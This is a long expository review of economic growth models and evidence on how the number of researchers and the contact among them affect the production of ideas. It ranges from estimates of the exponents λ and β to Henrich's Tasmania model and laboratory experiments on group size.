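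The conclusion does not follow if additional researchers on one product soon achieve very little. This happens in Young's own model, where the cost of a quality improvement rises exponentially with its size, so each doubling of the research cost adds only the same fixed amount to the improvement. *The Extreme Inefficiency* calls such severely diminishing returns empirically questionable and says they almost rule out scale effects by assumption. The argument about variety therefore depends partly on the value of λ for a single product, which the growth record does not provide.

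### Why steady growth reveals only λ/β

On a steady growth path, the growth rate of technology, g, divided by that of research labour, n, equals λ/β. For the United States from 1948 to 2014, this ratio is 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27. (Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 corresponds to about 0.32 because they used a slightly different method.) The pair λ = 1 and β = 3.7 fits this ratio, and so does λ = 0.5 with β = 1.8. Doubling both exponents doubles both the benefit of more researchers and the penalty for technology already achieved, and these changes cancel exactly as long as technology and research labour grow steadily.

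They do not cancel when the number of researchers jumps. Suppose research labour has been growing by 5.15 per cent a year, jumps tenfold, and then keeps growing at the same rate. Solving the equation for four pairs of exponents that fit the same past gives the following results.

| λ | β | Growth rate just after the jump | Technology after 1 year, relative to no jump | After 10 years | Eventually |
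|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 times as high | 1% higher | 8% higher | 88% higher |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 times as high | 3% higher | 24% higher | 88% higher |
| 1 | 3.7 | 10 times as high | 11% higher | 52% higher | 88% higher |
| 2 | 7.3 | 100 times as high | 38% higher | 77% higher | 88% higher |

All four economies have the same history and distant future, but they differ in how quickly the additional researchers produce results. That speed is what matters when forecasting the effect of a sudden increase in research labour.

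To estimate λ separately from the other exponent, economists need periods in which research labour grew unusually fast or slowly, to see how quickly technology responded. The American record has very little of this variation. *Estimating Idea Production* reports a correlation of 0.974 between research input and total factor productivity. At that correlation, 67 years of data help separate the two exponents only about as much as three independent observations would.

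A joint estimate from those data gives λ = 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β = 5.42 (standard error about 2.5). The 95 per cent confidence interval for λ runs from about −0.3 to 2.9, so it includes 0, where more researchers make no difference; 1, where each works independently; and 2, where progress rises with the number of pairs. The ratio λ/β is estimated much more precisely, at about 0.25 (standard error 0.06), provided that λ is positive. But the test for whether λ differs from 0 gives a p-value of 0.13, so the series alone are only weak evidence that this measure of research affected productivity at all.

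Even the ratio is less certain if the economy was far from its steady state, as Jones argued in 2002. Dividing the growth rates works well when λ is large, because technology then adjusts quickly to the number of researchers. When λ is small, productivity growth may still partly reflect conditions from decades earlier, so the result can be misleading.

### Evidence on λ alone

Some economists have estimated λ from patents, using differences between firms or countries in how much research they do. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) tabulates earlier estimates, which range from 0.12 to 0.34 in equations that relate patents to research and from 0.20 to 0.85 in Porter and Stern's work on OECD countries. The meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns puts the average at about 0.2, with some sign of publication bias and higher values when researchers measure research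 by labour.

These numbers are evidence against a λ above 1, but they probably understate λ. Random errors in the measure of research push the estimate towards zero, as do changes in patent law that alter the number of patents without any change in research. If a firm or country expands its research by hiring less able people, output also rises less than proportionally, even when nobody duplicates anybody's work, so adding equally able researchers could have a larger effect. Kuruc similarly argues that studies of firms growing within a given economy do not show what would happen if the whole economy and its population expanded together.

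Modellers mostly choose λ by convention. Romer set it to 1, and Bloom and colleagues' headline value of β also assumes a value of 1. Modellers who use another value usually choose one below 1, to allow for duplication. *Estimating Idea Production* recommends starting from a broad range of possible values when data are scarce and using the data to narrow it. The American series is too uninformative to narrow the range much.

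The value chosen for λ also affects what the evidence implies about how hard new ideas are to find. With Bloom and colleagues' ratio, β is about 3.1 times λ, so any positive λ gives a positive β, which means percentage improvements get harder to find. Absolute improvements also get harder only if β exceeds 1, which requires λ to be above about 0.32. At the meta-analysis average of 0.2, β would be about 0.6, and past discoveries would still help researchers add more each year.

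### Whether λ could exceed 1

Kuruc's model helps explain what a λ above 1 would mean. Kuruc assumes that a fixed share of the population does research, and measures progress by person-years lived instead of calendar years. Suppose a population of 10 billion makes an invention after 100 years, or 1 trillion person-years. If λ is 1, a population of 20 billion makes it after 50 years, which is also 1 trillion person-years. The larger population makes the invention sooner, but people at the same place in the sequence of lives have, on average, no better technology.

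If λ is 1.2, the larger population needs only about 44 years, or 870 billion person-years. If λ is 0.5, it needs about 71 years, or 1.4 trillion person-years, which is more person-years than the smaller population needs.

On this view, λ measures whether researchers achieve more by working at the same time than by working one after another. Later researchers can read their predecessors' findings and avoid repeating the work. λ can exceed 1 only if researchers gain more from working alongside each other than they lose by duplicating each other's efforts.

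Among research institutions, the number of co-author pairs grows as about the 1.2 power of size, which suggests how large the benefit of contact could be. If every idea came from a contact, and contacts were worth as much in large groups as in small ones, λ would be about 1.2 before any reduction for duplicated research. If researchers also had ideas on their own, λ would be lower.

Duplication can easily cancel this. In the example of researchers who pick at random among 100 leads, it lowers λ by about 0.07, to about 1.13, when their number rises from 10 to 20. With only 10 leads, it lowers λ by about 0.57, to about 0.63. Real researchers do not choose at random, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that λ could be above 1 in a small field with many open questions and well below 1 in a crowded one.

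Kuruc expects collaboration to dominate in small populations and duplication in large ones, but says he knows of no strong evidence on which dominates at present. He also thinks a single exponent λ is almost certainly too simple. A constant λ would implausibly mean that humanity gets the most research per person either by spreading people as thinly as possible over time (if λ is below 1) or by putting everyone into one period (if λ is above 1).

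Convincing evidence for a λ above 1 would require a sudden increase in the number of researchers in a field, for reasons unrelated to how promising the field was. The newcomers would have to be about as able as the existing researchers and have the same equipment per person. If better instruments or more computing power arrived at the same time, their effect would look like an effect of having more researchers. The rate of progress, measured by the value of ideas and not just the number of papers or patents, would then have to rise by a larger percentage than the number of researchers.

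Even that would not show that researchers had helped one another, since specialisation and larger markets can also raise λ. The market effect may be weaker than it seems, because in a simple version of Kuruc's model a larger market raises the price of a patent and the wage in ordinary work by the same proportion, so the share of people who choose research stays the same. To isolate the effect of contact, economists would need to compare groups of equal size and ability that differ in how freely their members can communicate, which they cannot do with national totals of researchers and productivity.

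## 1997 to 2023: growth models built on meetings and combinations

Romer, Jones and Young chose or estimated values for λ and β without describing how a researcher gets ideas. Other economists have tried to derive the exponents from such a description. In some of their models researchers combine existing ideas or search among possible ones, and in others people learn from those they meet. A is still the level of technology. N is the number of people who produce or exchange ideas, and k is the number of people each of them meets in a year, including those with nothing to teach.

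### Pairs of ideas and the capacity to test them

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get better ones. Each successful cross can become a parent, so the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of ideas. For example, 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. If one pair in ten yields a new idea, the next round starts with 595 ideas and about 172,000 untested pairs, which yield about 17,000 more ideas.

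But somebody has to test each pair. If one pair in ten yields an idea, a laboratory that can test 5,000 pairs a year finds 500 ideas a year, whether 172,000 pairs are waiting or 172 million. The main theme of *Recombinant Growth* is that growth is ultimately limited by our ability to process potential ideas into usable form, not to generate them. Once testing is the limit, the number of possible combinations has almost no effect on the growth rate.

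If each researcher tests a fixed number of pairs a year and there are enough untested pairs to keep duplication rare, λ is 1 even without contact between researchers. Contact would raise λ above 1 only if it helped researchers test pairs faster or choose better ones.

### Searching for the best idea

Samuel Kortum's 1997 search model treats each attempt at invention as a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) explains the model. Producers use only the best technique found so far, so a draw matters only if it beats that technique. After D draws, the next one has about a 1/D chance of doing so, whatever the distribution. Similarly, if the climate is stable, after 1,000 days of weather records today has about a one in a thousand chance of being the hottest so far.

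How much a new record adds depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes the rare, very good techniques. Kortum assumed a Pareto tail, in which the share of techniques more productive than x falls as x^(−1/u). Techniques ten times as rare are 10^u times as productive, so a higher u means more inequality between the best techniques and the rest. The productivity of the best of D draws grows roughly as D^u.

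If each of N researchers makes c draws a year, dD/dt = c·N. Setting A = D^u and working out its growth rate gives

(dA/dt)/A = u · c · N · A^(−1/u)

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 1/u. If u is a third, β is 3, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy. In this model ideas get harder to find because excellent techniques are rare and researchers have already found the easier ones. Long-run growth is u·n, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, so growth fades if that number stops rising. λ is 1 because each researcher draws independently, which is the head-count assumption again.

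### Combinations and thin tails

Jones was uncomfortable that Kortum's model leaves out combinations and needs the distribution of draws to have a Pareto tail. Many familiar distributions, including the normal and the exponential, have much thinner tails, so very good draws are far rarer. If the number of draws from them grows at a steady percentage rate, the percentage growth rate of the best draw falls towards zero.

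He solves this by treating each draw as a recipe made from a list of ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so M ingredients make 2^M recipes. In the table below, each recipe's productivity comes from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the best of D draws averages about ln D + 0.58. On the left, the number of ingredients doubles every round. On the right, there are no combinations, and the number of draws rises by a factor of 1,024 every round.

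| Round | Ingredients | Recipes | Best recipe | Draws without combinations | Best draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 | 1,024 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 20 | about 1 million | 14.4 | about 1 million | 14.4 |
| 3 | 40 | about 1 trillion | 28.3 | about 1 billion | 21.4 |
| 4 | 80 | about 10^24 | 56.0 | about 1 trillion | 28.3 |

With combinations, the best recipe almost doubles every round, whereas without them the best draw rises by 92 per cent, then 48 per cent, then 32 per cent. The number of recipes grows so quickly that it makes up for the scarcity of good ones, and productivity ends up growing at the same rate as the number of ingredients.

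The result holds for a fairly wide class of distributions, but not all. With a normal distribution, productivity grows half as fast as the number of ingredients. With a lognormal distribution, growth accelerates without limit. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans, productivity rises by a constant amount, so its percentage growth declines toward zero. The model therefore still depends on an assumption about the tail, although a more ordinary one than Kortum's.

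Jones assumes λ, as he did in his 1995 model, rather than deriving it from the combinations. Researchers add ingredients at the rate dM/dt = a·N^λ·M^φ, where a is a constant, λ describes whether researchers help or duplicate one another, and φ describes whether earlier ingredients make it easier or harder to add more. With exponential draws, A is proportional to M, so β is 1 − φ, and with normal draws it is 2(1 − φ). Combinations therefore help to explain how fast ideas get harder to find.

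Patent counts can test the two models against each other. In Kortum's model, a new record is a proportional improvement, so a constant number of records each year is enough for steady growth. He wanted to explain why the United States granted about 40,000 patents to its own inventors in 1915, 1950 and 1985. In Jones's model, each new record is only slightly better than the last, so the number of records each year has to keep rising for steady growth.

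Since 1985 the number of patents has risen steeply. The American patent office granted 390,000 in 2019, 186,000 of them to inventors in the United States. Legal reforms in the 1980s may explain some of the increase, but Jones finds that patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990. Kelly and colleagues used the text of patents to identify breakthroughs, meaning patents that were novel and influential. Their count rose more than twentyfold over the century, but it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, while economic growth showed no comparable change. The evidence favours Jones's model over Kortum's, but neither predicts such an uneven series.

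It is harder to explain how anybody could evaluate all those recipes, since adding the eightieth ingredient creates about 600 billion trillion new ones. Jones replies that people can dismiss most combinations at a glance, as chess grandmasters dismiss most moves, and that only the good ones take time. That may be right, but it assumes that Weitzman's limit doesn't apply. The model leaves out advice from colleagues, which could be very valuable if researchers differ in how well they spot promising combinations.

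### Growth from copying

Lucas (2009), in *Ideas and Growth*, assumes that all knowledge is held by individual people. An economy's knowledge is therefore what its members know, and it grows as they learn from one another. Lucas and Moll (2014), in *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, model this learning as random meetings between people who differ in productivity. Each person observes the productivity of whoever she meets and adopts that person's idea if it is better than her own. The other person need not learn anything in return.

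To find the growth rate, pick any level of productivity, z, and let P be the share of people above it. Someone below z gets above it by meeting someone who is already there. The share of people below is 1 − P, each of them meets k people a year, and a fraction P of those meetings are with someone above z. Therefore

dP/dt = k · P · (1 − P)

Epidemiologists use the same equation for the spread of an infection. It implies that the odds of being above z, P/(1 − P), grow at the rate k. Now suppose that productivity in the population has a fat upper tail like Kortum's, with the odds of being above z proportional to z^(−1/u). After t years the odds are proportional to e^(kt)·z^(−1/u). Someone at a fixed rank, such as the median, has fixed odds, so z at that rank has to grow as e^(kut). Everyone's productivity therefore grows at the rate

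g = k · u

which is the meeting rate times the inequality of knowledge. If u is 0.25, the threshold for the top one in a thousand is about 1.8 times the threshold for the top one in a hundred. With one meeting every twelve and a half years (k = 0.08), productivity grows by 2 per cent a year. If everyone knew the same things, u would be zero and meetings would teach nobody anything.

Population size does not appear in this formula. A country of 10 million and a country of 100 million grow equally fast if people meet as often and knowledge is spread as unevenly in one as in the other. The larger country has ten times as many meetings, but it also has ten times as many people who need to learn. In Romer's and Kremer's models, by contrast, one invention raises everyone's output, so the number of inventors matters. Lucas and Moll describe knowledge as rival in the short run, because each person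 needs effort and luck to meet the right people, and nonrival in the long run, because passing it on does not use it up.

Population (N) can still affect growth through k, the number of contacts per person. If k rises as N^0.2, which is near the top of the measured range, the growth rate rises in the same proportion, so doubling the population raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent.

### Choosing how much to learn

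In Lucas's model people learn as a by-product of working, but Lucas and Moll let them choose how much time to spend looking for better ideas. Each person spends a fraction s of her time searching and the rest producing goods, so her output is (1 − s)·z, where z is her productivity. More searching brings more meetings. She raises s until the output she would lose by searching a little more equals her expected gain from the extra meetings.

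In the basic version of the model, productive people search less than others because they lose more output when they stop work to search, and because fewer of the people they meet have anything to teach them. Growth equals u times the average of k over the whole population. A fatter upper tail speeds up growth because people learn more from each meeting on average and so search more.

People spend too little time learning, however. Someone who learns a better technique also becomes more useful to everyone who later meets her, but nobody pays her for that. A planner who took this benefit into account would have people spend more time learning, and Lucas and Moll work out taxes and subsidies that would have the same effect.

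These results depend on who can learn from whom. If people can learn only from others whose knowledge is close enough to their own, the least productive no longer search the most, because they cannot learn the best ideas. Lucas and Moll note that economists cannot observe such limits directly, though they change the model's predictions considerably. The inequality term may also change over time. *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms* (Chen 2023) changes the distribution from which firms draw their ideas. In its model, the upper tail of firm productivity thickens over time, and u rises towards 1.

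Because people choose k, it depends on what they can gain from learning and what they must give up to do it. A value measured in one setting may be a poor guide to another where meetings are easier to arrange or colleagues know more.

### Why copying runs out

The main objection to these models is that copying cannot produce anything better than the best idea somebody already has. In a finite population, everyone eventually learns that idea and growth stops.

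With u = 0.25, the most productive of 10,000 people is about ten times as productive as a typical person. If the others' productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, they catch up in roughly 115 years. Among 8 billion people, the most productive is about 300 times as productive as a typical person, and catching up takes about 285 years. So without new ideas, a larger population makes growth last longer but hardly affects its rate.

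Lucas and Moll avoid this outcome by assuming that the stock of good ideas waiting to be discovered is inexhaustible. In effect, there is always somebody more productive than the best people anybody has met. *Dancing with the Stars* (Akcigit, Caicedo and colleagues, 2025) sets out when such an assumption is necessary. Growth continues if either people's initial knowledge or an outside source of ideas has a fat enough tail, or if the outside source itself keeps improving; otherwise it eventually stops.

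One reply is to add an outside source of ideas, as Lucas and Moll do in an extension of their model. They find that the distribution of productivity eventually behaves as it did without that source. This supports the claim that meetings determine the pace of growth, but it does not explain where the better ideas come from. The models of König, Lorenz and Zilibotti and of Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti do not need an inexhaustible stock of ideas, because firms choose between innovating and imitating. Firms near the frontier innovate and move it forward, while those far behind find it cheaper to copy them.

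Erzo Luttmer replied in 2012 that small random changes in each person's productivity are enough. Some people stumble on improvements, others copy them, and the gains accumulate. In the simplest version, where the random change in log productivity has a standard deviation of σ per year, the growth rate is σ·√(2k). With σ at 5 per cent and k = 0.08, growth is again 2 per cent a year. Growth is zero without either discovery (σ) or contact (k), because the formula multiplies the two terms.

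Population has only a very small effect on growth in Luttmer's version. The physicists Éric Brunet and Bernard Derrida published an approximation for travelling waves of this kind in 1997. It implies that growth would be about 6 per cent slower than the formula predicts with a population of 10,000, and about 2 per cent slower with a population of 10 million. Multiplying the population by a thousand would therefore speed growth up by only about 4 per cent. A larger population makes more discoveries, but most of them improve on ideas already behind the frontier.

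### New ideas in proportion to population

Buera and Oberfield's *The Global Diffusion of Ideas* (2020), a model of how trade spreads technology between countries, gives population growth a much larger role. In their model, a new idea combines an original component with an insight from someone else. Its productivity is the original component, drawn from a Pareto distribution as in Kortum's model, multiplied by the other person's productivity raised to a power d between 0 and 1. If d is 0, nobody learns from anyone else and the model is the same as Kortum's. If d is close to 1, new ideas inherit nearly all the quality of the old ones.

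If the number of new ideas that arrive each year is proportional to population, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

N · A^(−(1−d)/u)

so λ is 1 and β is (1 − d)/u. With u at a third, β is 3 when people learn nothing from each other and 1.5 when d is a half. Learning from others makes ideas get harder to find more slowly, but it doesn't change the immediate effect of adding people. Long-run growth is n·u/(1 − d), where n is population growth, so it stops if the population stops growing. Akcigit and colleagues accordingly class the model as semi-endogenous.

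This result differs from Luttmer's mainly because the two models differ in how much of an old idea's quality carries over to the next. In Luttmer's model, a person improves her productivity by a percentage, however high it is, which corresponds to d = 1 and makes β zero. The disagreement is therefore much the same as the one between Romer and Jones, and adding meetings to the model does not settle it.

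Buera and Oberfield's equation also gives a λ above 1 if each new idea requires a separate meeting and k grows with population, because ideas then arrive in proportion to N·k instead of N. The applicable value depends on whether people are short of insights from others or time to work on the ones they have.

### Partners who become too alike

In the models so far, a meeting is at worst a waste of time. Marcus Berliant and Masahisa Fujita's *Knowledge Creation as a Square Dance on the Hilbert Cube* (2008) models how repeated meetings change the people involved. To create new ideas together, two partners need both common knowledge, to understand each other, and separate knowledge, to have something to contribute. Every idea they create together adds to what they have in common.

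Suppose both partners know equally much and share a fraction x of it. With equal weight on the common knowledge and on each partner's separate knowledge, they create ideas at a rate proportional to

(x · (1 − x)²)^(1/3)

In the model, two people create no new knowledge if they share none or all of what they know, and they create it fastest when they share a third. When they share 90 per cent, the rate is only about 40 per cent of the maximum. Two people who work only with each other gradually approach sharing everything, because all their new knowledge is common to both.

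They can avoid it by changing partners. In a group of four people who take turns working in pairs, each person develops a third of her ideas with each of her three colleagues. She therefore shares about a third of her knowledge with each of them, which is the best possible fraction. In a group of twenty who rotate in the same way, any two people share only about a nineteenth, and the rate is about 68 per cent of the maximum. Berliant and Fujita show that people who simply choose the most productive partner available often end up in small groups of the best size. (The best size is four only with these weights. It is larger if separate knowledge matters more.)

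Once people have sorted themselves into groups of four, doubling the population doubles the number of groups and therefore the number of new ideas. This makes λ equal to 1, even though everyone in the model needs a partner to have an idea.

The model leaves out the effort of finding new partners and learning their field, so it probably overstates how easily people avoid becoming too alike. Akcigit and colleagues discuss a similar danger in places where talent is concentrated. Inventors there may meet constantly but get few ideas from outside, so they have less and less to teach each other.

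### Inventors and their co-inventors

Until recently this literature was almost entirely theoretical, because economists rarely have records of who learned from whom. Akcigit and colleagues identified about 3.5 million inventors in applications to the European Patent Office from 1977 to 2010, matching names, addresses and co-inventors to work out which patents belonged to the same person. Around 2010, more than 70 per cent of patents had at least two inventors.

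Akcigit and colleagues measured the quality of an idea by the number of citations its patent received within three years. They measured an inventor's productivity by the citation-weighted total of her patents so far, and defined a team's leader as the member who was most productive the previous year. They counted one interaction for each past co-inventor who was more productive than the inventor just before the two first worked together. Inventors also learn from people with whom they never share a patent, so the researchers also counted every inventor in the same firm or region who was more productive.

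Akcigit and colleagues then tested whether team leaders who had accumulated more interactions by the previous year produced better patents. They controlled for team and firm size, conditions in each sector and region, and lasting differences between individual leaders. One additional interaction was associated with a rise in patent quality of about 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.06 citations, about 4 per cent of the average patent's total. They also give a figure of 21 per cent, but the average used for that figure counts every year without a patent as zero. The association was stronger in high-technology sectors, and it barely changed when they left out citations by the inventors' own firms or teams. Having worked with less productive co-inventors was associated with slightly lower quality, perhaps because those co-inventors took up time.

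The association with one additional better inventor was about 400 times weaker for someone in the same firm than for a co-inventor, and about 30 times weaker again for someone in the same region. But the average observation has 1.7 better past co-inventors, 568 better inventors in the firm and more than 17,000 in the region. Multiplying each number by its coefficient gives between 0.03 and 0.04 standard deviations in all three cases. These contributions overlap, so they should not be added together. The results suggest that the value of a contact falls very steeply as contact becomes less direct, and that having more inventors nearby is a poor substitute for working with them.

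It is less clear that the interactions caused the better patents. Comparing each inventor with herself over time rules out the explanation that able people have both more partners and better patents. But an inventor with a promising project may attract strong partners one year and file her best patent the next. To rule this out, economists would need to study cases where inventors' contacts changed for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

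### Putting the estimates into a growth model

Akcigit and colleagues combine learning from others with a model of invention. Inventors learn from teammates at a rate they choose, and from an outside source that covers everything else, such as experience, reading and individual discovery. Some inventors have an idea and hire a team to develop it. The quality of the invention depends on the leader's knowledge and the team's size, and producers use the invention to raise their productivity. Meetings therefore spread the knowledge that inventors use, and inventions move the frontier forward.

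They chose the model's twelve parameters to match 87 features of the data, including growth of 2.5 per cent a year. In the fitted model, an inventor meets about 1.2 others a year and draws on the outside source about once every two years, and the inequality of knowledge, u, is 0.27. The parameter for team size is so low that doubling a team raises the quality of its invention by only about 3 per cent. The benefit of teamwork therefore comes almost entirely from what members learn for later projects.

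Without interactions, growth in the model falls from 2.5 per cent to 0.24 per cent. Without outside learning, it falls to 1.51 per cent, or to 1.87 per cent if inventors respond by meeting more often. The two kinds of learning reinforce each other, because an inventor who learns from outside becomes more valuable to meet.

These figures probably overstate the importance of contact. The model is fitted partly to the association between past interactions and patent quality, which it attributes entirely to learning. If part of that association reflects good projects attracting good partners, interactions matter less than the model implies. The growth that remains without outside learning also depends on knowledge having a fat-tailed distribution, so that someone always has a better idea to copy. The model counts using an idea from a rival's patent as outside learning, so outside learning is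 not the same as working in isolation.

Akcigit and colleagues fix the number of inventors in their model, so they do not calculate the effect of increasing it. Their equations imply that ten times as many inventors would produce ten times as many inventions, if the new inventors were as able as the existing ones and met others equally often. Technology would at first grow ten times as fast, then its growth would fall back to the earlier rate, which depends on how fast individual inventors learn. By then the level of technology would be ten times what it would otherwise have been, but output would be only about 32 per cent higher, because in the fitted model output rises by 0.12 per cent for each one per cent rise in technology. More frequent meetings, however, would raise the growth rate permanently.

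## 2004 to 2016: evidence from small societies and laboratory groups

Inventors choose their collaborators, so it is hard to tell from patent records whether contact causes better ideas. Anthropologists and psychologists have therefore looked for settings where people have less choice about whom they learn from. Distance limits the number of possible teachers on a remote island, and an experimenter can set that number in a laboratory. Below, N is the number of people who can learn a skill from one another, which may be smaller or larger than the population of one settlement.

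### Henrich's model of Tasmania

When Europeans reached Tasmania, its people had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes. Kremer took contrasts like this as a sign that small populations invent slowly. Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that they can also lose knowledge. At Rocky Cape, a Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from about 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish bones then disappear from the record.

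In Henrich's model, successive rounds of learners acquire a skill such as net-making. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, but most copies are worse than the original and a few lucky ones are better. The copying loss, L, is how far the most common result falls below the original. The spread, S, is how much the results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

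The best of N people is then S · ln N above the group's average. The average copy falls short of that person by L − 0.577·S, where the constant 0.577 comes from the shape of the curve. Taking the shortfall from the lead gives the change in the group's average skill in each round:

Δz = −L + S · (0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if N exceeds a critical number, N* = e^(L/S − 0.577). If S is 1, a simple skill with a copying loss (L) of 6 has a lower N* than a hard skill with a loss of 8.

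| Learners in contact (N) | Change per round, simple skill | Change per round, hard skill |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | +0.10 | −1.90 |
| 1,000 | +1.48 | −0.52 |
| 4,000 | +2.87 | +0.87 |
| 16,000 | +4.26 | +2.26 |

The critical number of learners is about 230 for the simple skill and 1,670 for the hard one. For the hard skill, only about one copy in 3,000 is better than the original. Among 4,000 learners, somebody will usually make a better copy, but among 1,000 this happens only about once every three rounds, and the skill declines in the meantime. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep improving the simple skill while they lose the hard one. This fits Tasmania, where stone tools became finer after bone tools had disappeared. Henrich puts the number of learners there at 800 to 1,000. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants, leaves out children and possibly the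 old, and assumes that men and women learned different skills.

The model combines population and contact in a single number, N, which counts the learners who are in contact with each other. Learners of the hard skill improve by 0.87 per round if 4,000 of them form one network, but if the same people are split into four isolated groups of 1,000, each group gets worse. A small band that regularly meets its neighbours has an N much larger than its own membership.

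This model also has no fixed λ. One per cent more learners always adds 0.01·S to the change in skill, so the percentage effect depends on how fast skill is already improving. For the hard skill, λ is extremely large just above the critical number and falls to about 1.15 at 4,000 learners, 0.44 at 16,000 and 0.16 at a million.

Henrich considered whether Tasmanians had given up tools that were not worth making in a cold maritime climate. But in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, people hunted similar animals with bows, nets, snares and four kinds of barbed spear. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off Australia's tropical coast, had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of food-getting technology in 23 foraging societies, they tied with the Tasmanians for last place.

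### Toolkits in Oceania

A few cases could mislead, because a researcher can pick the ones that fit. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Earlier tests on continents had found no effect of population, but Kline and Boyd point out that those tests had no data on how much the groups met, and islands have clearer boundaries. Kline and Boyd counted each society's fishing and shellfishing tools and scored each tool's complexity by its working parts. According to a newspaper column by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16.

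In Kline and Boyd's data on island societies, those with more people had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Kline and Boyd measured contact much more crudely than population. Their data set records each society's contact with other islands only as low or high, according to RDocumentation.

In a simple regression on these ten societies, the number of kinds of tool is proportional to population^0.27, so doubling the population goes with about 20 per cent more kinds. At a given population, high contact goes with about 29 per cent more, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 per cent fewer to twice as many. Tonga, with high contact and 17,500 people, had 55 kinds, while Manus, with low contact and 13,000 people, had 28. But the Trobriand Islands, with high contact and 8,000 people,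 had only 19. Leaving out Hawaii hardly changes the population exponent, but its confidence interval then includes zero.

The exponent comes from comparing levels of technology across long-settled societies, so it corresponds more closely to the long-run ratio λ/β than to λ. It also does not show that learning from experts is the cause. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) notes that a large group also invents more tools simply because it contains more inventors. The data are therefore much better evidence that population matters than that contact does.

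### Experiments on group size

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues at the University of Montpellier divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 (Science News Explores, *Bigger groups make better tools*). The students watched demonstrations of how to draw an arrowhead, which was easy, and a fishing net, which was hard. They then played 15 rounds of a computer game in which they could learn from others in their group. Designs improved more often in larger groups, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*.

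Larger groups were also less likely to lose the net altogether. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, replied that the data showed the opposite, because people in larger groups did worse than they should have. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a person working alone would have an 80 per cent chance of making only arrowheads in the last round. If group members act independently, the chance that nobody in a group of N makes a net is 0.8^N.

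| Group size | Groups | Groups with no net in the last round | Share | Share expected if members act independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 53% | 64% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 41% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 8% | 3% |

The independent estimate fits well. Individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.11). Derex accepts that larger groups may keep the skill simply because they contain more people, and considers this the main way group size matters. For this outcome, the experiment supports population size as an explanation at least as well as it supports contact between people. Group size and the number of people to learn from also rose together, so the experiment could not separate their effects on design quality.

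Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, came closer to separating the effects of population size and interaction. They kept the number of people in each generation the same but gave each learner either one or five teachers from the previous generation. In one task, beginners had to recreate a picture with image-editing software, and performance improved over ten generations only when learners had five teachers. In another, the first generation was trained to tie difficult knots, and later generations lost the skill faster when each learner had only one teacher. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found a benefit from larger groups when 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles.

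Having more people to learn from does not always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distance improved over the generations only when people saw one predecessor's plane. With two or four, participants had better planes available to copy but did not make better ones. An exploratory analysis suggested that having too much to remember made it harder to pick out and copy the best design. In Henrich's model, everyone identifies and studies the best person without difficulty, so additional contacts can never do harm.

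### Why full contact can reduce variety

Contact can also slow progress for reasons other than memory. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, compared groups of the same size in a game where copying was easy. Their 144 participants, in groups of six, mixed ingredients three at a time to make a remedy for a virtual virus. A player could make 56 mixtures from the six starting ingredients, two of which yielded a new ingredient. These two mixtures opened separate series of improvements, route A and route B. Either route worked well for a while, but beyond the third improvement a player needed the latest ingredients from both.

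In twelve groups, everyone saw the mixtures of all five other members after each of the 72 trials. The other twelve groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials before returning to their own.

Fully connected groups did better at first because one player's discovery helped everybody. Yet none of these groups completed both routes, while seven of the twelve partly connected groups completed both and then combined them. With only twelve groups of each kind, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 experiments.

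If one player in a fully connected group finds the first ingredient on route A, the others adopt it because it scores better than anything they have. (In almost 70 per cent of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials.) Everyone then works on improving route A, which makes starting route B even less attractive, since its first step scores lower than what they already have. Each player's choice is sensible, but all six end up exploring the same route. Fully connected groups reached their best result after only 35 trials on average, less than halfway through the game.

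In the other groups, pairs could not see each other's results before contact, so a pair on route B would not abandon it for a better result on route A. When contact began, different pairs often had different results to share. Combining the two routes required contact, but contact had to come late enough. In two groups, pairs that had started on different routes all switched to the same one after meeting and could no longer combine the two.

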